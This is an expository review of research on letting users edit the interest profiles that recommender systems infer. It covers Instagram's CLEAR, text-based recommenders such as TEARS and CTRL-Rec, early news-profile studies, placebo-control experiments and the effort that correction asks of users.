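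Researchers could also avoid the deception by telling participants that some of the entries are false. Participants would then check more carefully than they would at home, so the result would be closer to an upper limit on what they can catch. If they still missed half of the false entries, a company would have good reason not to rely on users to find its mistakes.

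## Making an edit change the recommendations

A person can spot a wrong inference, correct it and still get the same recommendations. In the MovieLens trial, edits could not affect recommendations because they changed only later versions of the summary. Guo and colleagues describe how Meta made edits affect recommendations in CLEAR, giving the example of an invented user who adds "Painting" to their interests and suppresses "Reality TV".

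### Storing the edit

CLEAR converts the user's text into a standard form, runs it through the policy filter and stores the interest in one of four states.

| State | How an interest gets there | How long it lasts | Effect on recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred | The software proposes it and the person's history supports it | It may expire as the supporting events age | The recommender can use it to find and rank items |
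| Added | The user types it in, with or without any history | Until the user changes it | The recommender looks for matching items and favours them |
| Promoted | The user asks for more of an existing interest | Until the user changes it | Matching items get higher priority |
| Removed or suppressed | The user deletes it or asks for less | Until the user changes it | The interest leaves the profile, or the recommender filters out matching items |

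The last row covers two different wishes. Someone who deletes "Reality TV" may mean that it isn't one of their interests, or that they never want to see it again. An interface with only a delete button can't distinguish them.

CLEAR stores the user's edits separately from the inferred entries and gives the edits precedence. Suppose a user suppresses reality TV and then watches a clip that a friend sent. The software may infer an interest in reality TV again when it next updates the profile, but the suppression still applies. Someone trying to give up betting videos needs edits to persist like this. But an edit can also outlast the preference behind it. A user who suppressed "baby names" after a miscarriage might want the topic back two years later and not remember why it never appears.

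### Getting matching videos into the feed

Recommenders can't score every video for every person, so they first retrieve a pool of candidates and then rank it. If the pool contains no painting videos, no change to the ranking will produce one. Edits to priorities can fail for the same reason. If a hotel site retrieves its 50 cheapest hotels before ranking them, a traveller who lowers the weight on cost will only see the same 50 in a different order.

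CLEAR therefore uses the stored interest to retrieve candidates, in four ways:

- It searches for the interest's label and for rewordings suited to the person's profile.
- It looks for videos that tend to attract the same viewers as the ones that support the interest.
- It looks for videos whose numerical representation is close to that of the interest.
- It uses a generative model to propose videos.

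A new interest such as "Painting" may have no supporting videos, so the system doesn't require any. It starts with searches based on the topic and adds the search based on behaviour once there is behaviour to use. The behaviour search accepts a video only if it is both close to the person's viewing and on topic. Otherwise it might return a painting video unrelated to the person's tastes, or a video about something else that painting fans like.

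The ordinary ranking software then ranks the candidates against everything else in the pool. It has little evidence that this user likes painting, so CLEAR gives matching videos a temporary bonus and can reserve a few of the top positions for them. The ordinary history records which of these videos the user watches or skips, and the recommender may begin to find suitable painting videos without CLEAR's help.

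### How much the extra machinery adds

Instagram showed a matching video later the same day for an average of 79.6% of a user's newly declared interests. The average covers one week and only includes people who watched more than ten further videos that day, so it leaves out those who made an edit and closed the app.

A program decides what counts as a match, and it is sometimes wrong. A separate AI model analyzed a sample of the matched videos and classified 87.2% of the impressions (individual showings of a video) as on topic. If each interest had received only one video, with the same error rate, the 79.6% would fall to about 69%. The real reduction is probably smaller, since some interests received several videos.

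Users would have received a matching video for some of these interests even without special treatment. To measure the difference the treatment made, Meta randomly assigned users to five versions of the system, each with one more layer switched off than the last.

| Layer removed, in order | Loss in same-day delivery |
|---|---|
| Ranking bonus for added interests | 8.7 percentage points |
| Reserved top positions | 11.1 points |
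| Filtering and suppression of unwanted topics | No measurable change |
| Retrieval of candidates for the interest | 13.7 points |
| All layers | 33.5 points |

If the full system in this experiment delivered a video for about 79.6% of new interests, the stripped-down version did so for about 46%. This estimate is rough because the experiment defined delivery slightly more narrowly. Still, it suggests that more than half of the interests counted as successes would have received a video anyway, probably because people often add topics they already watch.

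The loss measured from removing each layer depends on the order of removal, because the layers work together. Suppose that 70% of new interests get a video when a system has both dedicated retrieval and reserved positions, 50% with retrieval alone, 45% with reserved positions alone and 40% with neither. Removing the reserved positions first lowers the share by 20 points, and then removing retrieval lowers it by another 10. In the opposite order, removing retrieval lowers it by 25 points and removing the reserved positions by 5. The total drop is 30 points either way, but retrieval looks less important than reserved positions in the first order and more important in the second.

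In its experiment, Meta removed the ranking bonus first, while the reserved positions could still put a painting video near the top, so the 8.7-point drop may understate what the bonus can do. It removed retrieval last, when the retrieved candidates could no longer receive the bonus or fill reserved positions. Removing retrieval first would probably have caused a drop of more than 13.7 points. To separate the effects of the three delivery layers properly, Meta would have to test all eight combinations of them.

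How much each layer contributes also depends on the measure. When the researchers counted only the first 16 videos a person saw, each of the three layers accounted for 12 to 13 points. The evidence supports keeping all three, but it doesn't show which is most important.

### Showing less of a topic

Adding a topic and suppressing one require different methods. To add painting to a user's recommendations, a system has to find one good painting video, but to suppress reality TV it has to recognise every reality TV video, including those the ordinary recommender picked for other reasons.

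CLEAR's existing filter removed videos that belonged to the same predefined group as the suppressed interest. In a separate randomized experiment, Meta also lowered the ranking of ordinary recommendations that resembled the suppressed topic. Compared with the filter alone, the share of suppressed interests that reappeared was 11.8% lower on the same day, 21.8% lower after seven days, 15.3% after 14 and 24.0% after 28.

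These are relative reductions, and Guo and colleagues don't give the underlying rates. If 30 of every 100 suppressed interests had reappeared on the same day under the old filter, about 26 would have under the new one; if 80 had, about 71 would have. The measure also records only whether a topic reappears, so cutting someone's reality TV from ten videos a day to one would not count as an improvement.

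### Keeping one topic from taking over

If CLEAR promoted every painting video it found, painting could soon fill the feed. It therefore keeps a running count of how much of each interest a person has seen, with older views gradually counting for less. When the count for painting is high, CLEAR promotes painting videos less, and as the count falls, it can look for new ones. The count includes videos that the ordinary recommender chose, because otherwise CLEAR might keep adding painting videos to a feed that already had plenty.

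Meta tested this real-time count and retuned limits on volume together against an earlier version that updated once a day. Over six days, Meta's measure of days with flooding fell by 15.4%. Guo and colleagues don't define how much of one topic counts as flooding or report how common it was.

The opposite problem is an interest that gets a burst of videos and then disappears. Meta's earlier policy stopped looking for videos to match an interest once it reached a fixed age. A newer policy reserves some capacity for recently added interests and gives the rest to eligible interests that have had the least exposure lately. Under this policy, the share of active interests for which the user watched a matching video for at least three seconds rose, a relative increase of 8.34%.

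### Recommenders that work from the profile itself

CLEAR adds an editable list of interests to a recommender that also learns from everything else a person does. Other researchers have built recommenders that rely more on an editable profile.

*Editable User Profiles for Controllable Text Recommendations* (Mysore, Jasim and colleagues, 2023) describes LACE, a system that recommends research papers using a list of concepts, such as "sentiment analysis". LACE takes sentences from papers the user has chosen and assigns them to the concepts they fit best. It represents each concept by the average of its sentences, so "sentiment analysis" means something different for a linguist than for a marketing researcher. If the user excludes a concept, LACE ignores that concept's sentences when it ranks new papers. If the user renames a concept, LACE sorts the sentences again.

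In a simulation with 280 pairs of users and concepts, LACE's top 20 recommendations captured 36.7% of the relevant material on a concept before any edit. Selecting the concept raised this to 49.8%, and excluding it lowered it to 25.9%. A good deal of the unwanted topic therefore remained after exclusion, perhaps because sentences filed under neighbouring concepts still matched it.

Twenty computer science researchers also tried LACE. They began by deleting about five concepts each and adding one. After that they mostly selected or excluded existing concepts (7.2 times on average) and rarely added new ones (0.7 times). Their recommendations improved, but so did those from a simpler system that only let them exclude papers. The difference in improvement wasn't statistically significant.

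Penaloza, Wu and Gouvert (2024), in *TEARS*, let the user or designer choose how much an editable summary counts. Their software turns the summary into one set of numbers and the person's ratings into another, then mixes them:

user = α × summary + (1 − α) × history

At α = 1 only the summary affects the ranking, and at α = 0 editing the summary doesn't change the ranking. The researchers train the two sets of numbers to be compatible, so the same software can produce recommendations from any mixture of the two.

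A language model simulated edits by rewriting summaries to swap people's favourite and least favourite genres. The recommendations changed more as α rose, but accuracy was highest at an intermediate value. On one film dataset, recall in the top 20 was 0.30 for a conventional recommender, about 0.26 for models that used only a summary, and 0.31 to 0.32 for mixtures built on that recommender. A designer who sets α for the best accuracy will therefore give edits less than their full effect.

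Smaller edits worked too. In each test, the researchers picked a film ranked between 100th and 500th and replaced one sentence of the summary with a short description of the film's themes. With α at 1, the film typically rose by tens of places, though someone looking only at the top ten often wouldn't see the change.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, leave the existing recommender in place and add the user's written request to its score:

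total = usual score + w × match with the request

Suppose film A has a usual score of 0.8 and matches the request at 0.1, while film B scores 0.5 and matches at 0.9. With the request's weight w at 0.2, A still ranks higher, at 0.82 to B's 0.68. B moves ahead only when w exceeds 0.375. Below that, the request changes both scores, but the user sees the films in the same order.

Asking a language model to judge every film against every request would be far too slow. The researchers instead had one make 220,000 such judgments in advance and trained a faster model to imitate them. The system processes each new request only once and can use it to retrieve films as well as rank them. In a study, 19 users of the film site Letterboxd rated how easily they could express their preferences at 6.2 out of 7, compared with 3.2 when they had only genre and decade filters. The matching is still sometimes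 imprecise. A request for films with a green ogre returned two Shrek films, followed by *Kung Fu Panda*, *Jumanji* and *Hook*.

Öncel and colleagues tested their text-based recommender, CCBR, by having a language model add one attribute to a profile or delete every reference to it. Recommendations generally moved in the intended direction, though common film genres such as drama were harder to shift because they overlap with many others. The loss in accuracy varied a great deal. Recall in the top 20 fell from 0.438 to 0.426 for films with one conventional model, but from 0.429 to 0.298 for songs with another.

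In their system, deleting "enjoys horror" reduced the number of horror films in the list. Changing it to "dislikes horror" did so consistently only when the researchers had trained the system on profiles that included dislikes. A system trained only on what people like has no examples from which to learn how a dislike should affect the ranking.

### Testing whether new wording changes the order

*SteerEval* tests this more widely, with 19 film genres and 75 content warnings, such as "the dog dies". For each of these 94 tags, the researchers took ten users' profiles and added a sentence asking for more or less of it. They compared how the old and new profiles ranked the same 100 films, 50 with the tag and 50 without. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen film with the tag ranks above one without it.

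With a language model scoring the films, requests for more raised this probability by 0.048 on average, and requests for less lowered it by 0.027. These effects were usually small. Of the 2,500 possible pairs of a film that has the tag and one that doesn't, requests for more changed the order of about 119, and requests for less about 67. Requests for more had an effect in the right direction for 89 of the 94 tags, and requests for less did so for 76.

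A faster method, which ranks films by how similar their descriptions are to the profile, did better on requests for more of a kind of film, but it moved films up when asked for less of them. Adding "does not want to see mystery movies" makes a profile more similar to descriptions of mystery films, because both now mention mystery. On average, the method moved unwanted films up almost as much as the language model moved wanted ones up. A designer using this kind of ranking should make "no mysteries" a separate filter instead of including it in the profile text.

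Asking to avoid films in which the dog dies, one of the content warnings, changed the order of only about three pairs in 2,500. The researchers had given the ranking model only a title and a short description of each film, which rarely mention whether the dog dies. When they added a label stating whether each warning applied, the average effect of asking for less of the content a warning covers grew about tenfold. The tests used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. Newer models probably have more information about films, but a label would still be safer for a viewer who finds such scenes distressing.

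Rewriting the whole profile takes more effort than adding a sentence, but it worked better, perhaps because it removed older statements that contradicted the request.

In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, Mamie and van den Bergh (2026) found that editing a user's profile had almost no effect on the order of one system's recommendations. They rebuilt a 2024 system by Jerome Ramos and colleagues that reads a written profile and predicts how many stars the person would give an item. The rebuilt system predicted ratings about as well as the original. They then changed a profile's stated taste from romantic comedies to crime and mystery thrillers, and used the system to score 330 films divided equally among romance, action and crime.

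Predicted ratings rose for all three genres, including by 0.086 stars for crime and 0.059 for romance. The difference between those two increases could easily be due to chance. Crime films went from 28% to 30% of the top 50, an increase of one film.

To see why, it helps to split a predicted rating into parts:

rating = overall average + profile effect + film effect + match between them

An edit that changes only the profile effect adds the same amount to every film's predicted rating. Films predicted at 4.1, 4.0 and 3.9 stars might become 4.3, 4.2 and 4.1, which leaves their order unchanged. Only the last part can move crime films up the ranking for someone who likes crime. In this system, that part accounted for 16% of the variation in predicted ratings when the model's input included film descriptions, and 4% when it included only titles.

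Mamie and van den Bergh trace the problem to training. The system learned only from items people had chosen and reviewed, so its training data never paired a crime fan with a romance they would have skipped. It could predict ratings fairly well by learning which people rate generously and which films their viewers tend to like. When the researchers mixed one film a person had liked with 99 that person had never rated, the system ranked the liked film little or no better than chance, and worse than a plain list of popular films did.

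They conclude that the problem is the training objective, and that written profiles can still work. The results from TEARS and CCBR fit that explanation, since both learn to pick a person's items out of a whole catalogue. But a company could use the Ramos design, get good accuracy scores and readable profiles, and not notice that edits do nothing. It could easily check for this by swapping two people's profiles and seeing whether their rankings change.

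None of these tests involved editing a trade-off. When a ranking uses an explicit weight on cost, as in the laptop example, changing the weight alters the scores by a known amount. If the system stores "prioritizes cost" only as a sentence, the designer would have to test whether rewording it changes the ranking.

### Four ways an edit can fail

| Failure | What the person notices | How a developer can check |
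|---|---|---|
| The system ignores the edit | The recommendations look the same | Rank the same items with the old and new profiles |
| Later inference overwrites it | The edit works for a while, then the old entry or its effects return | Add behaviour that contradicts the edit, update the profile and rank again |
| The system applies it too broadly | Things the person wanted disappear | Ask people to label a sample of what the system removed |
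| It floods the feed | One topic crowds out the others | Track the topic's share of the feed before and after the edit |

People can easily misdiagnose the first failure, because feeds change all the time. A new painting video may appear by coincidence after an edit, and an edit may move a film from 300th to 260th without changing the top ten. Developers can compare rankings made at the same moment with and without the edit, but users can't.

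In Mozilla's 2022 study of YouTube, even the best control prevented less than half of unwanted recommendations. The study is a well-known example of an edit being ignored, and Carroll and colleagues cited Mozilla's work in 2025 as evidence that platforms' controls often don't work. Mozilla tested reactions to single videos and channels, but some platforms have since begun letting people name a topic they want to avoid. Instagram stores that topic until the user changes it, and Meta has followed the effect for 28 days. We still can't tell whether Instagram's control works better than YouTube's did, because Mozilla counted unwanted recommendations, Meta counts topics that reappear, and Meta has published only the improvement over its own earlier filter.

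CLEAR's separate storage is meant to keep edits from being overwritten, but Guo and colleagues don't report a test in which users' later behaviour contradicted their edits. A system that combines a text summary with the user's past ratings, as TEARS does, can also weaken an edit without changing the text. The summary may correctly state that someone no longer likes horror while their ratings still lead the system to recommend horror films.

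The best evidence on edits applied too broadly comes from a week-long test of DiscomfortFilter, a browser extension, with 24 users of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024, *Constructing and Masking Preference Profile with LLMs for Filtering Discomforting Recommendation*). People described what they didn't want to see, and a language model hid matching posts. One participant asked not to see anything about relationships between mothers-in-law and daughters-in-law, and the tool also hid content from a novel she liked. She discovered this from the tool's record of what it had hidden and why, and added an exception for fiction.

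Each participant labelled ten hidden posts and ten visible ones. Of the 240 hidden posts, participants wanted 173 hidden, a precision of 72.1%. The paper reports a recall of 84.4%, but that figure depends on the equal split between hidden and visible posts. In real use, the tool hid only 124 of the 1,093 posts it processed per person. At the sample's error rates, about 89 of those 124 were hidden correctly, and about 129 of the 969 visible posts should also have been hidden, so recall would be about 41%. The tool was removing posts people wanted and missing more than half of those they didn't, so making its rules stricter or looser would have reduced one problem and worsened the other.

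Flooding is easy to overlook because it scores as a success on the usual measures of steerability. If a user adds "Painting" and half the feed turns into painting videos, the system has delivered a match on the same day and moved the ranking as the user asked. Meta has published how often declared interests reach a minimum share of recommendations, but not how many users got more than they wanted.

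## Measuring whether corrections improve recommendations

An edit can change a ranking in the way the person asked and still leave them with worse recommendations. To tell whether a correction helped, researchers need a way to measure recommendation quality. They have used four measures, all of which can give misleading results.

| Yardstick | What counts as an improvement | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
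| Past behaviour | The recommender finds more of the items the person has already chosen | It penalises people for changing their minds |
| An assigned task | More of the list is relevant to a topic the researchers chose | Participants may want something other than what the researchers marked as relevant |
| Later behaviour | The person likes, watches or buys more of what they see | Behaviour can follow habits the person wants to break |
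| The person's own judgement | The person rates the recommendations more highly | Having a control can raise ratings even when the list is no better |

The easiest way to evaluate recommendations is to test them against past behaviour, because this needs no new participants. Researchers hide some of the items a person chose and check how many of them the recommender finds. The recall figures for TEARS and CCBR come from tests of this kind, which are reasonable for a profile that nobody has edited. But if someone edits their profile because their preferences have changed, the test still scores the new recommendations against their old choices, and so counts the change as an error.

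Suppose researchers hide ten films that a viewer liked from a recommender, eight horror films and two documentaries. The recommender's top 20 includes four of the hidden horror films and one of the documentaries, so its recall is 0.5. The viewer has since tired of horror, suppresses it and asks for documentaries. The new top 20 includes both hidden documentaries but no horror films, so recall falls to 0.2 even though the viewer got what they asked for. A system that ignored the edit would still have scored 0.5.

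The same drop would occur if the viewer still loved horror and had suppressed it by mistake, so past behaviour can't show whether a correction is right. It is also a poor test of a newly added interest, because the viewer may have no history with it.

### Early experiments with reader profiles

The first experiments on editing had mostly discouraging results. Rudström and Waern (2001), in *Can readers understand their profiles?*, studied software that learned people's interests and filtered information to match. Profiles worked better when readers began by describing their own interests, and the advantage lasted after the software had learned from their feedback. But editing a profile that the software had learned didn't improve the filtering. Readers' ratings of the profiles also didn't correlate with how well the profiles filtered.

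Waern later published a longer study, *User Involvement in Automatic Filtering* (2004). *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems* (Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues, 2007) reports that readers in Waern's study could improve incomplete or bad profiles but typically harmed good ones. As in the planted-error example, a good profile has fewer errors to fix and more correct entries to lose. Readers also couldn't see the effect of their edits until the next batch of news.

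Schaffer and colleagues found a similar split in their 2015 study of film profiles, which measured recommendations against people's own ratings. The researchers interpret their figures as showing that the error in predicted ratings fell by 6.7% for people whose recommendations started out poor and rose by 1.1% for those whose recommendations started out good.

Some of this split may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good or bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Someone whose first recommendations happened to include several bad guesses will probably get a more typical set next time, even if they don't edit their profile. Schaffer and colleagues had no comparison group of people who didn't edit their profiles, so their figures don't show how much of the change came from editing.

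### YourNews

Ahn and colleagues thought readers might edit their profiles better if they could see the results at once, so they built YourNews, a news site that reordered its recommendations as soon as a reader changed the profile.

YourNews kept a profile for each of eight topics, such as business or health. It picked out the 100 words with the most weight from the articles a reader had opened, giving more weight to words that were common in those articles but rare elsewhere. It scored articles by how closely their words matched the profile, and halved the scores of those more than a week old.

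A panel beside the news showed the profile's words, with the most important in larger type. Readers could strike out a word with one click, restore it with another, or add words of their own. When they pointed at a headline, they saw the article's key words, which helped them predict how an edit would affect that article.

Ten graduate students tested the site. They acted as information analysts, gathering passages for reports on school security after several school shootings in the United States and on food contamination after E. coli outbreaks. Each student used the editable profile for one topic and a version with a hidden profile for the other. They had 15 minutes per topic in each of two sessions, and the second session included more recent news. The researchers had people mark 456 articles as relevant, marginally relevant or irrelevant to the topics.

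| | Hidden profile | Editable profile |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of the students' reports | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Share of main events covered, food contamination | 75% | 60% |
| Share of main events covered, school security | 78% | 71% |

The recommendations were worse too. With the hidden profile, over 90% of the top-ranked stories in the second session were at least marginally relevant. With the editable profile, about 71% of the top 20 stories were fully relevant on average, but this varied widely between students.

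Students who edited more tended to get worse rankings. On the topic of school security, one student removed 15 words and added one, and only 30% of that student's top 20 stories were relevant. Two students who changed nothing got 94% and 100%. Counting each removal as about four edits best fitted the results, so Ahn and colleagues concluded that removals did roughly four times as much harm as additions.

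That estimate depends heavily on one student, who made 15 of the 29 removals in the whole experiment. On school security, a line fitted to all five students' results falls by about four percentage points of precision per edit, but by only about two without that student. Bad recommendations could also have led to the edits, because people have more reason to edit when their recommendations are bad. That student's list was already less than 40% relevant at the start of the second session.

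The comparison between the two versions is stronger evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned the version each student used for each topic. But with only ten students, one or two bad results can account for much of the difference. The paper reports the gap between the rankings as highly significant, probably because the test counted every refreshed list as a separate result, even though many lists came from the same student.

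The students didn't seem to notice that the editable version performed worse. They rated their overall experience 3.9 out of 5 with it and 3.4 without it, and their confidence in finding useful news 3.75 with both versions. None of the differences between the versions was statistically significant. The paper labels 5 as the worst score but treats higher scores as better throughout, so the labels are probably reversed.

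Participants rated the usefulness of adding words at 4.1 after the first session and 2.9 after the second. In interviews, many said they had expected their edits to have more effect, and found the key words for each article more useful than the profile.

### What counted as relevant

Many of the students also complained about repeated news. YourNews could filter out some duplicates, but much of what it recommended was news they already knew. Ahn and colleagues suggest that students made some of their edits to try to push those stories down the list.

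Precision can understate the value of editing when it counts stories the user already knows as relevant. Suppose 18 of a student's top 20 stories are relevant, but the student already knows what 12 of those 18 say. After the student deletes a few items from the user model, 14 of the top 20 are relevant and only four of those are familiar. Precision falls from 0.90 to 0.70, but the number of useful new stories rises from six to ten.

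However, deleting words is a clumsy way to avoid repetition. A student who has read enough about one shooting might delete the name of the town, and the site would then also rank new developments there lower.

Repetition also doesn't explain why the students' reports covered fewer events. Each topic had about nine main events, and a second story about the same event earned no extra credit. Students with the editable profile still missed, on average, about one more event on food contamination than those with the hidden profile.

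A more basic objection is that the students had no particular interest in either topic. Their profiles recorded what they had read for an assignment, and the researchers decided which articles were relevant. The experiment therefore tested whether people could improve a filter for somebody else's question, not whether they could correct a description of themselves, which might be easier because they know more about themselves than about an assigned topic.

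*NewsMe* (Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky, 2007) reports a similar experiment with 20 graduate students, whose profiles were lists of articles. After reading a story, students could add it to their tracked news or to a blacklist, and move or remove it later. In the comparison version, the software tracked every story they opened.

Neither version gave significantly more precise recommendations. Only four students edited their lists in the second stage of the experiment, and only three in the third. On each topic, the student who made the most changes had the least precise recommendations. For news about the war in Iraq, that student's precision in the second stage was about 10%, while everyone else's was at least 31%. In the third stage, though, the same student's precision was 4.4%, close to the 4.9% and 6.0% of two students who had changed nothing.

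NewsMe therefore adds little evidence that editing does harm. It also compared two ways of collecting feedback, so even a clear difference between profiles with and without editing would have been hard to attribute to the edits.

### Where control helped

Control has had better results in search. Ahn and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people did 15% better when they could see and change the terms a search system added to their query. In *A Roadmap to User-Controllable Social Exploratory Search* (2018), di Sciascio, Brusilovsky and colleagues cite later work, also led by Ahn, which found that letting people choose how to combine each query with their stored profile could improve every aspect of performance.

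Di Sciascio and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 79 people gathered documents for an imaginary essay on an unfamiliar computing topic. Everyone could select keywords and adjust their weights. For 36 of them, the search tool also had three sliders that set how much the ranking depended on the documents' text, tags from earlier users, and the bookmarks of people with similar interests. The researchers scored the rankings by how high each document ranked when someone bookmarked it.

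They conclude that the version with sliders did better when people actively used all its controls, but the evidence is indirect. The 22 people who moved a slider also used the keywords more, and people who used the keywords more had higher scores. Overall, those 22 were estimated to score lower than the people without sliders, though the difference was not statistically significant. The 22 had also chosen to use the sliders, so they may simply have been more diligent.

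Bookmarks are also an imperfect measure of ranking quality, because people tend to look at the top of a list first. Someone who bookmarks the first few plausible documents will give the ranking a high score even if better ones are further down.

More control doesn't always help in search either. *Interpreting User Feedback as Goals Instead of Just Data* (2014) describes a search tool whose more precise controls seemed to limit its performance on broad tasks, where people benefit from unexpected results.

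Search controls sometimes work better than profile editing, perhaps for three reasons. A searcher usually has a specific question in mind and can judge whether the results answer it. Moving a slider changes only the current search, not the stored profile, so a poor setting does little lasting damage. The searcher also has only a few controls to try, while a YourNews reader had to guess which of 100 words was causing the problem.

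In the profile studies, the most promising results came from adding information the system lacked. Rudström and Waern's readers got better filtering by describing their interests at the start. In Schaffer and colleagues' study, adding films reduced errors for people who started with poor recommendations, even without the live updates that made deletions useful. A profile editor could therefore make it easy to add an interest and to preview the effect of deleting one.

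None of these experiments asked people to correct a priority such as "prioritizes cost". A weight on cost may work more like a search slider than a list of keywords, since a traveller can set it for a single trip. Researchers would still have to test whether setting it leads travellers to hotels that suit them better.

### Likes and skips on Instagram

In a study published by Meta, Guo and colleagues looked at Instagram users who had declared at least one interest. They compared recommended Reels that matched a declared interest with the other Reels recommended to the same group. Users liked 11.55% of the matched Reels and 9.90% of the others. The ratio of positive to negative taps on content controls was 6.44 for matched Reels and 2.95 for the others.

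However, users spent 10% less time on each matched video than on other videos, and were 1.6 percentage points more likely to skip it within three seconds. That is roughly 16 more quick skips per 1,000 videos shown, about the same as the increase in likes.

These mixed results could mean that people approve of a topic they asked for but don't always enjoy the videos. They could also reflect differences in video length, since people spend less time on a short clip even if they watch all of it.

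Guo and colleagues call the comparison descriptive. It can't show whether declaring interests improved anyone's recommendations, because the difference in likes could appear even if edits had no effect. Someone who loves painting will probably like more painting videos than other videos, whether or not they have added "Painting" to a list. CLEAR also counts a video as matched when the ordinary recommender chose it for another reason. And people may tend to declare interests in topics, such as pets, whose videos get many likes from everyone.

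To know whether a matched video improved the feed, Meta would have to compare it with the video it displaced, which may have been better than average. A painting video in one of CLEAR's reserved top positions could replace something the user would have liked even more.

A randomised experiment could account for displacement. Meta could apply some users' edits immediately and delay others', then compare the two groups' likes, skips and satisfaction across the whole feed. Its published experiments on CLEAR's serving layers assigned users at random but mainly measured whether the right topics appeared.

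Guo and colleagues also compared matched recommendations with videos people watched through Instagram's search. The matched recommendations had 1.9 times the like rate, 26% more viewing time and a quick-skip rate 8.4 points lower. This comparison is even harder to interpret because someone looking for a particular clip may skip many search results before finding it.

### Controls that do nothing

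Asking people whether their recommendations improved avoids some of these problems, but having control can itself affect their answers. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* cites research in which giving people control made them more satisfied even when it reduced accuracy. They may have valued having a say enough to accept less accurate recommendations, or they may have assumed that a system they could adjust must be working better.

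The Letterboxd users in Carroll and colleagues' study were also more satisfied with their recommendations when they could make written requests (5.7 out of 7, compared with 4.9). They knew when they could make requests, so their expectations may explain some of the difference. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) reviews experiments in which describing a function that didn't exist changed how people judged a system.

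*The Illusion of Control* (2018), by Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues, tested a slider that was supposed to adjust the popularity of posts in a social media feed. One version worked, while another put the posts in random order. People were more satisfied with their feeds when they had a slider, whether or not it worked. When the results weren't what they expected, they often blamed themselves.

The researchers also looked at the controls people used on their actual social media accounts and found that using these controls had little effect on satisfaction. People often got what they wanted in other ways, such as scrolling quickly past posts.

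A larger experiment found a much smaller placebo effect. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, had 762 American adults browse a Twitter feed for a minute. Each person had a working popularity slider, a fake one, a button that only swapped the first two threads, or no control. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was equivalent to about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. Vaccaro and colleagues had found a difference of about one point.

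One reason for the small average effect is that only 28% of the people with the fake slider used it. Those who did were slightly more likely to feel in control (the estimated probability rose from 8% to 12%) and to be satisfied with the feed. Using the working slider had a similarly small effect. Follow-up experiments with 123 Twitter users, which copied more of the original study's design, also found only a small difference.

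*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* gives another reason to doubt that placebo controls have a large effect. In 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get the outcome they preferred. But this research covers choices between things such as lottery tickets with equal odds, which few people expect to differ, whereas people do expect a slider marked "popularity" to have an effect.

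The 0.8-point improvement in Carroll and colleagues' study is larger than the placebo effect Hsu and colleagues found but smaller than the placebo effect in the original experiment. Expectations could therefore explain a small part of the improvement or all of it. The researchers would have needed a third version, which accepted people's requests but did not act on them, to measure how much.

A blind comparison would avoid deceiving anyone. After a traveller changes the weight on cost, a booking site could generate one list of hotels from the old profile and one from the new. It could show the lists side by side, unlabelled, and ask which the traveller would rather book from. If edits made no difference to quality, people would choose the new list about half the time.

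If 60 out of 100 travellers preferred the new list, the true share could plausibly be between 50% and 70%, so a convincing study would need several hundred people. Some travellers would recognise the new list by its more expensive hotels. But they would be judging hotels they could book, and some might find that they preferred the cheaper list after all.

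## Limiting the effort that correction asks of users

A blind comparison could show whether a correction improved the recommendations, but the traveller would have to read two lists of hotels to take part. Every correction takes some effort, and it can take more than the better recommendations are worth. The effort has five parts:

1. Reading the entries
2. Judging whether each one is right
3. Editing the wrong ones
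4. Checking whether the edits worked
5. Keeping the profile current as preferences change

When a profile is mostly accurate, reading and judging entries probably takes the most time. In Meta's review, people judged about 18 entries each and rejected two. Suppose it takes five seconds to read and judge an entry and 15 seconds to edit one. A user then spends 90 seconds finding the two errors and 30 seconds fixing them. Making edits instant would save 30 seconds, while showing half as many entries would save 45 but might hide one of the errors.

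Checking the result can also be tedious. For *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media*, Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 24 people as they tried filters for offensive posts on a mock feed. Several kept switching between the settings and the feed to see what had changed. One participant said that the more time they spent curating their Twitter feed, the more it irritated them when unwanted posts still appeared.

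### How much work people report

*SteerEval* lists low effort among the qualities of an ideal steerable recommender but doesn't measure it. Other researchers have asked people about effort, often with NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that covers mental demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people think they did.

*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of describing a custom feed for the social network Bluesky. All 400 participants first described the feed they wanted in their own words. About half then wrote a second description with the help of written advice, such as to consider what they wanted to avoid. The rest answered an AI interviewer's questions about the feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities of a good post. For example, when one person asked for news about their community, the interviewer asked which region they meant.

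The interview took longer, but participants rated it about as mentally demanding and effortful as writing. They also reported less time pressure (2.8 against 3.9 on a scale from 0 to 20) and slightly less frustration (3.4 against 4.0). Answering a question may be easier than filling an empty box. One person who had only the written advice was afraid of getting the description wrong.

The extra time brought a modest improvement. After the interview, 48% of participants preferred the new feed and 29% preferred the one from their first description. With written advice, 33% preferred the new feed and 28% the first. People saw 20 posts from each feed, and the interview gave them about one more post they liked and one fewer they disliked. But they were describing a feed from scratch in a paid session of about 40 minutes, so the study can't show whether people would answer such questions unpaid,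 or how hard they would find it to check a profile that software had written.

Typing a request doesn't have to feel like much more work than using a menu. In the study by Carroll and colleagues, 19 Letterboxd users rated their effort at 3.6 out of 7 when they could make written requests and 3.4 when they had only filters. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but 19 users are too few to reliably detect a small increase.

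An older experiment tested whether adding more controls adds more work. Jin, Tintarev and Verbert (2018), in *Effects of Personal Characteristics on Music Recommender Systems*, asked 240 crowd workers to build a playlist from Spotify recommendations. They tested all eight combinations of three controls:

- Choosing which favourite artists, songs and genres the recommender started from
- Setting how much each of these counted
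- Removing or reordering the recommended songs

People with no controls reported the lowest cognitive load. The first two controls each raised it, but people with two controls didn't report significantly more load than people with one. Perhaps choosing an artist makes more sense when you can also decide how much the artist counts.

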